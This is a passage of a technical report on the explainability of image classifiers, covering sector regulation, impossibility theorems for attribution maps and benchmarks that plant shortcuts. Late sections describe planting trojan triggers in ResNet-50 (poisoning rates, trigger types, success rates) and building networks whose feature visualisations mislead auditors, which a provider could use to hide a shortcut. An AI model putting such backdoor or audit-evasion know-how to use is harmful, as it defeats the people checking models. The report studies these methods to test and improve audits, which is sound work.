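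Explainability can support this argument but is not its goal. An engineer might use attribution maps to check whether the detector responds to people or to the stripes of pedestrian crossings and, if it responds to the stripes, collect images of people crossing elsewhere. The maps would be one piece of evidence among many. The approach does not depend on explaining detections to the driver, which would be of little use because at 108 km/h a car covers 60 metres in the two seconds a driver might take to look at an attribution map.

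Vehicle law focuses on record-keeping. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that stores when the system was active and when it signalled the driver to take over. After a crash, investigators can use these data to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but they would need the camera images and the model itself to establish why the perception model missed a pedestrian.

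Standards for industrial computer vision cover explanations even less. *State of play and future directions in industrial computer vision AI standards* (Stefanidou, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 standards, finished or in development, from ISO, IEC, IEEE and European and national bodies. Seventeen apply across sectors, two concern healthcare, one manufacturing, and one defence and security. The researchers sorted them under six topics: accuracy and performance, system design, security and risk, data quality, ethics and privacy, and biometric identification. Interpretability is not one of them, although the researchers list it among the aspects they set out to examine.

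Some of the 21 standards could still mention explanations under another heading, such as ethics. The list also includes no car or aviation standards, not even ISO/PAS 8800, which had appeared about three months before the review. But the finding agrees with the drafts prEN 18281 and prEN 18288 (see section 3).

Stefanidou and colleagues call for standard metrics, audits and testing methods for transparency, and for separate standards for each sector because operating conditions differ so much. They also complain that too many bodies write overlapping and sometimes contradictory documents. The call for sector standards partly conflicts with this complaint, since each new standard adds another document. A shared test of faithfulness could reduce the conflict if sector rules specified only who receives the explanation and how quickly.

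### How the sectors compare

The sectors differ most in how they handle explanations for the person who uses a model's output. A radiologist can usually re-examine an image, so the medical guidelines cover explanations for radiologists at length. A pilot has less time, so EASA requires the company to justify what it shows the pilot and when. In cars, only the engineers receive the explanation.

| | Medicine (FDA) | Aviation (EASA) | Cars (ISO/PAS 8800) |
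|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives an explanation? | Reviewers get a description of the model; users get labelling, and a heat map only if the company includes one | Engineers, certification staff and investigators; separately, pilots and other users | Engineers and safety assessors |
| When? | With the application and at purchase; with the output only if the device has such a display | During development and after flights; in operation, when the user needs it and has time | During development and after problems on the road |
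| What evidence must the applicant show? | Performance on independent data, with results by site and subgroup; validation of any explanation tool | Documented needs and methods for each audience, monitoring, recording, and validity of explanations given to users | An argument that the model is safe enough, backed by data, tests and protective measures |
| Is it binding? | Draft guidance is not; regulations for particular device types are | Concept paper is not; EASA proposed specifications in November 2025 | No |

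## What has been proved about the limits of explanations

Regulators in medicine and aviation ask companies to validate the explanations they show to users, but let the companies choose the test. Some tests cannot work because the explanation does not contain the information the regulator wants. Researchers have proved this for several kinds of attribution map and found related problems in accounts of how a network works internally.

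### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of models, any attribution method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing when someone uses its attributions to infer how a model behaves. Section 2 described completeness for integrated gradients. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method related to the Shapley–Shubik method from section 2. The theorem appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

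A case with one input shows how this happens. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and take two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5, and 3 − 2x after that

The second model rises steeply to 2 and then falls back to 1. Integrated gradients averages the slope between baseline and input, then multiplies by the distance of 1:

IG(f) = 1 × 1 = 1

IG(g) = 1 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2)) = 1

The attributions are equal, but at the input the slope of f is +1 and the slope of g is −2. If x rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.8. If x is the brightness of the metal marker and the output is the pneumonia score, a slightly brighter marker raises one model's score and lowers the other's, although both have the same attribution map.

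Anyone who sees only the attribution has to answer the same way for both models. If they answer "rising" with probability p, they are right about f with probability p and right about g with probability 1 − p, so the two success rates add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

The general proof constructs such pairs for any complete and linear method. With a single input, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) minus f(baseline), and the shape of the graph in between has no effect on it. Some models simply add up separate functions of many inputs. Linearity reduces these to the one-input case, provided the method gives zero to any input that a function ignores, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. One can then redraw one of the functions so that it has whatever slope one likes near the image, and compensate elsewhere. The theorem therefore assumes that the models can bend often enough,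 which neural networks easily can, and that there is an interval of possible values on both sides of the input. (A pure white pixel has no room above it, but the example works equally well if one looks only at darker values.)

This worst-case result shows that misleading pairs exist, but not how often a trained classifier belongs to one. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested image models and got results near chance, which suggests that the problem is not confined to invented functions.

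A company cannot produce a complete attribution map without someone choosing a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof. Suppose a model outputs 5 for every image. No pixel has any effect, so every pixel should get an attribution of zero, but without a baseline, completeness would require the attributions to add up to 5.

### Correlated inputs

Rankings of features have a different problem when two features carry nearly the same information. Suppose marked films are also darker, and retraining the X-ray model sometimes produces a version that relies more on the marker and sometimes one that relies more on darkness. A faithful ranking must put the marker first for one version and darkness first for the other, so it cannot also be stable, meaning the same for both versions, unless it leaves the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026)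 gives a computer-checked proof of the general result and proposes averaging the attributions over many retrained models. The average is more stable, but it describes the whole collection of models rather than the one the hospital buys.

Attributions can also be correct about the model and still mislead people about the disease. Imagine that the brightness of the lung depends on both pneumonia and X-ray exposure, while a strip of film beside the body shows exposure alone. A sensible model would compute

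score = lung brightness − strip brightness

The strip gets a weight of −1, although exposure has no connection with pneumonia. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and several other methods assign importance to suppressors. A regulator who saw the strip highlighted might conclude that the model had learned a shortcut, when it was correcting for exposure.

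### Different maps for the same predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a simple way to change a gradient map without changing any prediction. Add the same function g(x) of the image to the raw score of every label. The softmax formula from section 1 becomes

exp(z_k + g) / Σ_j exp(z_j + g) = exp(g) exp(z_k) / (exp(g) Σ_j exp(z_j)) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

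The factor exp(g) cancels, so the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of each raw score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

Suppose the X-ray model gives a film raw scores of 1.9 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia, which makes the probability of pneumonia 0.87. Now add g to both scores, where g is five times the brightness of one lung pixel. If that brightness is 0.4, the scores become 3.9 and 2, and the probability is still 0.87. But the gradient of the pneumonia score at that pixel rises by 5. By choosing g carefully, a provider could make the map highlight the lungs when the model uses only the marker, and no test of the model's predictions would reveal the change.

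The result applies to vision models because Simonyan's saliency maps and the usual form of Grad-CAM both start from raw scores. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates it on VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, Grad-CAM maps computed from raw scores highlighted the upper left corner of the picture instead of the football, while maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

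Using probabilities stops this trick but doesn't make gradients reliable in general. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a tiny, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the gradient at a pixel can change by up to 10. Ordinary training may never produce such a ripple. A more practical worry is that the loss gradient is close to zero when a model is very confident, so even slight noise can dominate the map.

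Although raw-score gradients can be arbitrary, those of ordinary networks often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that they partly reflect how typical the image is of its label, which differs from what made the model prefer that label. When they trained a network to strengthen this link, its gradients did better at identifying unimportant pixels, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. A simpler penalty on large gradients also improved the maps and left accuracy at 76.6%. They advise using raw-score gradients only with models trained in one of these ways. They also recommend that deletion tests like the one in section 2 measure changes in probability or accuracy, because a test based on raw scores can be distorted in the same way as the map.

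### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm a network carries out. They often look for a circuit, a part of the network that on its own gives the same outputs as the whole network, and then work out what each unit in it does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this procedure leads to a single answer. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate.

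One of these networks had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for them in the activations. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

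When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. These exhaustive counts on toy networks prove that explanations need not be unique, but not that every network has more than one.

There is little evidence on images. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. But those last layers had only three units each, and telling a 0 from a 1 is much easier than reading a chest film. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies real language models and reports alternative circuits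 more often for uncertain answers than for confident ones. If image classifiers behave similarly, the mechanism would be hardest to identify on borderline films, where a radiologist most needs help.

### When any algorithm fits

A stricter test of a proposed mechanism uses interventions, and the theory behind it is called causal abstraction. Suppose a researcher thinks that the X-ray model first detects whether a marker is present and then uses the result to make its diagnosis. She chooses an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, one of which is meant to represent "marker present". She replaces the value of that coordinate for an unmarked film with its value for a marked film, converts the coordinates back into activations and runs the rest of the network. If her hypothesis is right, the diagnosis should change to pneumonia. Interchange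 intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the result the hypothesis predicts.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this test becomes uninformative if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task then passes the test on every network that solves it. If the marker and cloudy lungs always occurred together in the films under study, both the marker algorithm and the algorithm "look for cloudiness, then diagnose" would pass perfectly.

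The proof depends on every input leaving a different pattern of activations in each layer. An unrestricted map can then work like a lookup table, identifying which films the activations came from and making each swap produce the output the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting", because the map has to memorise the network's response to every case. The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, and a researcher with limited data might not find it.

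In practice, they found such maps quite easily. With a non-linear map, untrained language models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a task of identifying who receives an object in a sentence. The examples used for scoring were separate from those used to fit the map, so testing on new data would not have exposed the problem. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. In a smaller network, however, one of three candidate algorithms stayed at around 50% even with non-linear maps.

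Several of the theorem's assumptions suit image classifiers. The inputs must be countable, and digital images are because each pixel has a limited number of values. The network must also keep different inputs distinct. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers almost certainly do this before training, so vision transformers probably meet the condition too. Convolutional networks may not, because setting negative values to zero and keeping only the largest value in each block both discard information, so two slightly different images could end up with identical activations.

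Restricting researchers to linear maps removes the trivial result. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers linearity a plausible rule of thumb, since later parts of a system can easily read out linearly encoded information, but notes that researchers have questioned it in both neuroscience and deep learning. Linear maps can also link causally unrelated features. In *Parasite Features* (2026), some of them made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Even an exact match between network and algorithm does not establish where in the network each variable is represented, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

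### Ways around the theorems

Each theorem concerns particular questions, and a method that fails on one question may answer another. A plain gradient is not complete, but it tells f and g apart immediately, because it is +1 for one and −2 for the other. (It would fail on the levelled-off score in section 2, where integrated gradients succeeds.)

Direct testing is more widely useful. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once someone has defined the question, running the model repeatedly can outperform many complex attribution methods. For f and g, two evaluations are enough, at 1 and 1.1. To find out how much the X-ray model depends on the marker, the developer could take 200 marked films, paint over the marker, and compare the scores. This takes 400 runs of the model, a tenth of the number RISE needed to produce a map for one image on VGG-16. But the developer has to suspect the marker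 first, and has to replace it with something that looks like ordinary film, or the patch itself could change the score. An attribution map can still help the developer find features to test.

Restricting the model is another solution. If every permitted model has the form wx, an attribution of 1 at x = 1 means that the slope is 1, and no misleading pair exists. The second step of the concept bottleneck model in section 2 is linear in the same way before its score becomes a probability, so the theorem does not apply to that linear part. However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Its positive result is for models that attribute their outputs to groups of features.

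Having many valid mechanisms may also matter less if an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it, a pragmatic view that Méloux and colleagues discuss. A developer who wants to remove the marker's influence could use any explanation that leads to a successful repair. But an accident investigator who has to say which mechanism caused a missed pneumonia is in a harder position, because two incompatible explanations could both fit all the evidence.

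### What a standard may infer

A standard should not accept a dark area on an integrated gradients map as proof that the model ignores that area. In the one-input example, the model's output could rise and then fall back to its starting value between 0 and 1, which would give an attribution of zero at a point where the slope is steep. A standard could require the provider to state a specific question, such as how much the pneumonia score changes when the marker is removed, and to answer it by changing images. The provider would report the number of films, what replaced the marker, and the margin of error.

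If a product displays attribution maps, the standard could require the provider to declare the method, the baseline, and whether the maps are computed from raw scores or probabilities. Changing any of these can change the map without changing the prediction.

A standard should normally treat a proposed internal mechanism as, at most, consistent with the tests. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that auditors need to examine the assumptions behind an explanation as well as its score. One check they list is to run the same method on a null case, such as a random model, and confirm that the result gets worse. Sutter's results on untrained language models would have failed this check. Before starting the analysis, a provider should also state which kinds of alignment map it will allow, since it could otherwise keep making the map more complex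 until the preferred algorithm fitted.

One favourable study of a mechanism is weak evidence, even if it is peer-reviewed. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same network behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly correct, but that their methods made them impossible to compare.

None of these results justifies a ban on heat maps. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that heat maps are accurate, but a particular map of a model may still be accurate, and a provider can support that claim with direct tests on the model.

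## Tests on models whose behaviour is known in advance

Researchers usually cannot tell whether an attribution map is right, because nobody knows for certain what the classifier relies on. To test explanation methods, they therefore train classifiers for which they do know. For example, they could add a metal marker to every pneumonia X-ray in a training set, then check that adding or removing the marker changes the trained model's diagnosis. A good explanation method should highlight the marker for this model but not for a second model that ignores it, since a method that finds the same fault in every model is useless.

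A simpler version of the design destroys what a network has learned. Any explanation of the learned behaviour should then change.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers. They worked back from the output through 17 blocks, recomputing the attribution maps as they went. They did the same with smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes cannot be describing what the original network learned.

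In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps cannot explain how images relate to their true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. Their maps look sharp and convincing, but they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sudden changes in brightness without using a classifier.

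After several blocks had been randomised, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar to the original, but when signs were included, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map, whatever the model's parameters. Suppose four pixels from a handwritten digit have brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1, and gradients 0.3, −0.7, −0.2 and 0.5. Multiplying each gradient by the brightness, which integrated gradients approximately does when the baseline is black, gives 0, 0, −0.2 and 0.5. If scrambling the network changes the gradients to −0.6, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.3, the products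 become 0, 0, 0.4 and −0.3. Both nonzero values have changed sign, but the background is still blank and the digit still stands out. A radiologist who saw only the absolute values in such a map of a chest X-ray might recognise the ribs and lungs and take this as a sign that the model was working.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

The choice of images can decide the result. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same. Similar maps are then no evidence about the method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the group of objects that included the espresso. Guided backpropagation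 highlighted only the espresso for a network trained on this task to about 77% accuracy, but highlighted both photographs for an untrained network.

Yona and Greenfeld rely largely on example maps, which are weak evidence for recommending guided backpropagation but enough to refute the claim that the method's maps never depend on the model. They also point out that plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass the test on these tasks, so it may be too weak to help anyone choose between methods.

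Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the tests measure similarity. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. For maps A and B, one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Suppose a method ignores the model and draws random static. Two of its maps have a covariance of about 0. If both variances are 0.04 and C₂ is 0.0009, the factor is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. The maps appear to have changed almost completely, which counts as an excellent result. Plain gradient maps are noisy, so noise may explain part of their success.

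Scrambling may also change the network less than expected. Many modern networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its 1,000 label scores still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also stay partly the same. Even without skip connections, strong activations tend to dominate later layers. They proved that if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the chance that random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution is at most about 3%.

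Occlusion tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs blurred the patches that each map ranked highest. Guided backpropagation did substantially better in these tests than plain or integrated gradients, as did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. The researchers, several of whom had helped to invent LRP, concede that occlusion tests have faults too, since blurred images are also unnatural. Because the two kinds of test disagree, neither is a safe way to rank the methods on its own.

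Making a method pass the sanity checks is also fairly easy. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) got LRP and gradients multiplied by the input to pass by using the gradients of all labels instead of only the chosen one. The paper claims only that this change "possibly" improved the maps.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether scrambling changes the explanation at all. This seems right. If a method's maps stay the same after scrambling, on a task where the correct map differs from a random network's map, that is a good reason to reject the method. But a similarity of 0.2 between the maps before and after scrambling is not better than one of 0.3.

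### Shortcuts that the investigator does not know about

A hospital that buys the X-ray model needs to know whether a map depends on the model, and also whether it would expose the marker to someone who hadn't thought to look for one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dog breeds. They planted three cues: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. The model sorted the hand X-rays into five age groups, and the tag appeared on those of children who had not reached puberty.

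To check that each model had learned its shortcut, they added the tag to untagged images that the model had not assigned to the tagged label, and counted how many switched to that label. A model counted as flawed if more than 85% switched. A normal model had to stay below 10% for every cue and every label.

The table gives Adebayo and colleagues' SSIM results for the tag in the hand X-rays. As a rough guide, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

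| Method | Flawed model, tagged film: match with a map of the tag alone (higher is better) | Untagged film: similarity between the flawed and normal models' maps (lower is better) | Normal model, tagged film: match with a map of the tag alone (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
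| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Guided backpropagation, which failed the 2018 tests, was best at highlighting a tag that the model used. But all four methods also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. With plain gradients, the score was 0.65 for the flawed model and 0.56 for the normal one, a small difference for an investigator who sees one map and must decide whether to reject a product. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even on images that contained it.

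The middle column is harder to interpret. With three of the methods, the flawed and normal models produced only weakly similar maps of untagged films. However, an investigator normally has only one model and cannot make this comparison. She would see scattered highlights on an untagged film, with nothing to suggest a tag.

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) gave fewer false alarms, and it detected the tag and the stripe when the investigator tested for them. But it missed the blur even when tested for it, and the scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal any of the three cues. Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, gave more prominence to images with the planted cue when the model was flawed. But the investigator again had to suspect the cue already, in order to choose a test image that contained it.

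The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of the three types of explanation. The explanations made them more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those who used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

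### Information that people cannot see

The heat maps may contain more information than people can use. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human investigator with a second classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 flawed models and 100 normal ones on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the second classifier to tell flawed models from normal ones using the explanations of 140 of these models, and tested it on the explanations of the other 60. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With heat maps, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square in the corner, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise. With influential training examples, the figures for the same cues were 89%, 88% and 80%.

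It often succeeded even on images without the cue. Accuracy with heat maps was 84% on images that had the label associated with the square but not the square. The heat maps therefore contained the information in the same situation where Adebayo and colleagues found their methods ineffective, although often in a form that people could not perceive.

Cardozo and colleagues also questioned the earlier similarity scores. On their shapes, an ideal heat map scored 1.000 for detecting a known cue and noise scored 0.965, so the scale barely distinguished perfect explanations from worthless ones. In the X-ray study, by contrast, two random images would score close to 0. SSIM values seem to depend heavily on the images and how they are processed, so one should not compare them between studies.

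A hospital could not easily copy this approach. It would need many models with known flaws of the same kind as the flaw it was looking for, and the shapes are much simpler than chest films. Accuracy of about 80% could also produce mostly false warnings if few products are flawed. Suppose 10 of 100 products rely on a shortcut, and the second classifier correctly classifies 80% of the flawed products and 80% of the sound ones. It would flag 8 flawed products and 18 sound ones, so more than two thirds of its warnings would be false.

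### Labels decided by a coin toss

Planting a cue does not guarantee that the model will use it. Suppose every pneumonia film carries a marker but also shows cloudy lungs. A model could reach high accuracy from the lungs alone, and a map that did not highlight the marker would then be correct. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier experiment that paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds. A network could classify those pictures accurately from either the animals or the backgrounds alone, so the correct map would not necessarily show only the background. They made a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which reported that some methods are more prone to false positives than others.

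They solved this by making the original evidence useless for predicting the label. For the X-ray model, this would mean giving each film a new label by coin toss, then stamping a marker on every film labelled "pneumonia". A model that uses only the lungs would then be right about 50% of the time, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the presence or absence of the marker.

Zhou and colleagues did this with photographs of bird species that are easily confused, using 1,000 training images per species. They trained 100 networks of the ResNet-34 type, each on two species and one kind of alteration: blurring, a change in brightness or hue, noise, or a watermark. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy on test images. For these they measured how much of the total attribution fell inside the region F where alterations could occur:

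Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |s_i| / Σ_i |s_i|

Here s_i is the attribution of pixel i, and the second sum covers the whole image. The correct value is close to 100% whatever the size of the region. A random map scores 40% if the region covers 40% of the image.

None of the five methods consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, about halfway between a random map and a perfect one. The other four were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of an image.

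This test is probably the fairest of the planted tests of attribution, because nobody has to guess what the network uses. However, the correct answer is only a region of the image. If the alteration is a change in hue, a perfect attribution map would show where the hue had changed but not that hue was the reason for the network's output.

Zhou and colleagues also explain how deletion tests can reject a correct map. Suppose the film has markers in two corners and the model needs only one. Blanking out one corner leaves the score unchanged, so the test treats that corner as irrelevant, although the model used it as much as the other. A test with planted evidence avoids this error, provided the researchers count both corners as part of the correct region.

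### Planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used a technique from computer security to plant 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 network. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen label whenever a particular trigger appears. The researchers altered a small part of ImageNet and trained the network for two more passes through the data. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

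| Type of trigger | Examples | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog"; a strawberry makes a red wolf a "goose" | 92% to 98% |
| A style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin makes any image "ice cream"; wood grain makes a ladle a "capuchin" | 82% to 100% |
| An object that occurs naturally | A fork makes any image a "cicada"; a donut makes any image a "spoonbill" | 31% to 43% |

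For each patch trojan, one training image in 3,000 was altered, or about 430 in all. Each patch covered 64 × 64 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, about 8% of the area.

Sixteen attribution methods were tested on an easy version of the task, in which the image already contained a patch trigger. The test measured how well each method's map matched the position of the patch, in ResNet-50 and in VGG-19. Most methods struggled to do better than an edge detector. This agrees with the 2018 warning but is a much harsher result, because the network responded to one obvious object and the investigator had a picture of it.

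In practice an investigator may have no picture containing the trigger, and maps of other images cannot reveal it. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested methods that generate images to make the classifier give a chosen label. These included several kinds of feature visualisation and "robust feature-level adversaries", which use an image generator to make patches that push the classifier towards the label. On average, the adversaries were the best at helping people identify the triggers. The researchers then developed two variants of this method, one of which searches for combinations of natural images.

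The generating methods outperformed the attribution maps despite having less information, but Casper and colleagues still saw much room for improvement. The test was also easier than a real investigation because the methods were given the label that each trojan produced. Someone examining a network with 1,000 labels would not know to investigate "cicada".

### Feature visualisations that mislead

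Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks to defeat feature visualisation. Images produced by optimisation look very different from photographs, so they added a small circuit that distinguishes the two. The unit under study responds to photographs as it did before, but the circuit changes its response to optimised images so that the optimisation ends at an unrelated picture the researchers chose. Someone who studied only the visualisation would describe the unit wrongly, even though the network's behaviour on photographs stayed practically the same.

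A provider could use this trick to hide a unit that responds to metal markers. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that unaltered networks process optimised images very differently from natural ones, which gives some reason to doubt visualisations even when nobody has tampered with the network. A developer could check a visualisation by comparing the optimised image with real films that activate the unit.

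### Agreement with an outside reference

Some tests compare the explanation with a reference obtained another way, rather than with a planted behaviour. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated birds made of separate parts, such as beaks, wings and feet. A program can redraw a bird without its beak, and the researchers can measure how much the classifier's score changes. If the score changes a lot, a faithful explanation should rank the beak highly. The test measures faithfulness because its reference comes from the model's own behaviour. It is harder to do with chest X-rays, because nobody can cleanly remove the heart from an image of a real patient.

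In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) measured how well seven attribution methods located signs of disease that radiologists had outlined on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did worse than a separate group of radiologists.

This result does not show that the maps were unfaithful. For the X-ray model, a faithful map of the corner would score 0 against a radiologist's outline of the lung, and an unfaithful map of the lung could score close to 1. Agreement with a radiologist measures plausibility, because the outline marks where the disease is, not what the model used. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about every comparison with human judgement, since people and models can reach the same answer from different evidence.

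A low score therefore has at least two explanations. The map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model relies on the wrong part of the image. To tell which, researchers would have to establish independently what the model uses, for example by covering the outlined area and measuring how much the model's score changes.

Comparing a heat map with outlines is still appropriate when a company claims that the map shows doctors where the disease is. The map is then a diagnostic output, and a hospital can reasonably demand that it be as accurate as a radiologist. But the company should not present the score from this comparison as evidence of how the model reached its diagnosis.

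### Vision transformers and sparse autoencoders

Most of these results come from convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2016. Researchers still use the randomisation test on newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, a vision transformer designed to be easier to interpret, and found that scrambling the weights changed the maps considerably. This rules out the worst kind of failure for HiT, in which the maps don't depend on the model's weights. The result is not evidence about other transformers, and by Binder's argument the size of the change does not show how good the maps are.

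The lack of a known answer is a more serious problem for sparse autoencoders. Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new image where a feature would be active, and scored the clicks against RISE heat maps. They acknowledge that an attribution map is "only a proxy ground truth". When they scored the same clicks against maps from a second method, HSIC, the six transformers ranked in broadly the same order. This makes the comparison between the models more credible. But both methods treat the network as a black box and could share the same errors, so their agreement does not establish that either located the features correctly.

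A planted marker would be a stricter test. A developer could train a transformer on labels assigned by coin toss, as Zhou and colleagues did with their birds, and then train an autoencoder on its activations. If a feature for the marker exists, it should be active on nearly all marked films and few others, and setting it to zero should reduce accuracy to about 50%. The number of marked films that activate the feature matters because, as Lan and colleagues warn, a feature that seems to represent a concept may fail to activate in some cases when another feature has absorbed them. A developer who looked only at the nine films with the strongest activation would miss those cases.

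The oldest conclusion still holds: a convincing appearance is no evidence that an explanation is faithful. Later tests with planted behaviours have strengthened it. Rejecting guided backpropagation outright is not justified, because its performance depends on the task. It is also reasonable to conclude that attribution maps can often highlight a visible, localised cue when the test image contains it, though they may highlight the cue in sound models too. It is not yet clear how far the figures apply to today's large vision transformers.

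### What a pass would prove

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than real ones. Casper and colleagues note that networks learn trojans particularly strongly, and Adebayo and colleagues required their flawed models to change their answer in more than 85% of cases. A real shortcut might add only 0.1 to the pneumonia score. It might also be spread over the whole film, like a scanner's texture, or occur alongside real signs of disease. Few of the planted cues had these properties, and the methods performed worst on those that did, such as the blurred background.

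A perfect score on a small benchmark would also leave considerable statistical uncertainty. A method with a true detection rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of finding all 12 trojans planted in a benchmark (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). A method with a perfect score could therefore still miss roughly one flaw in five, assuming that real flaws resemble the planted ones. Testing on more trojans would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not make that assumption any safer.

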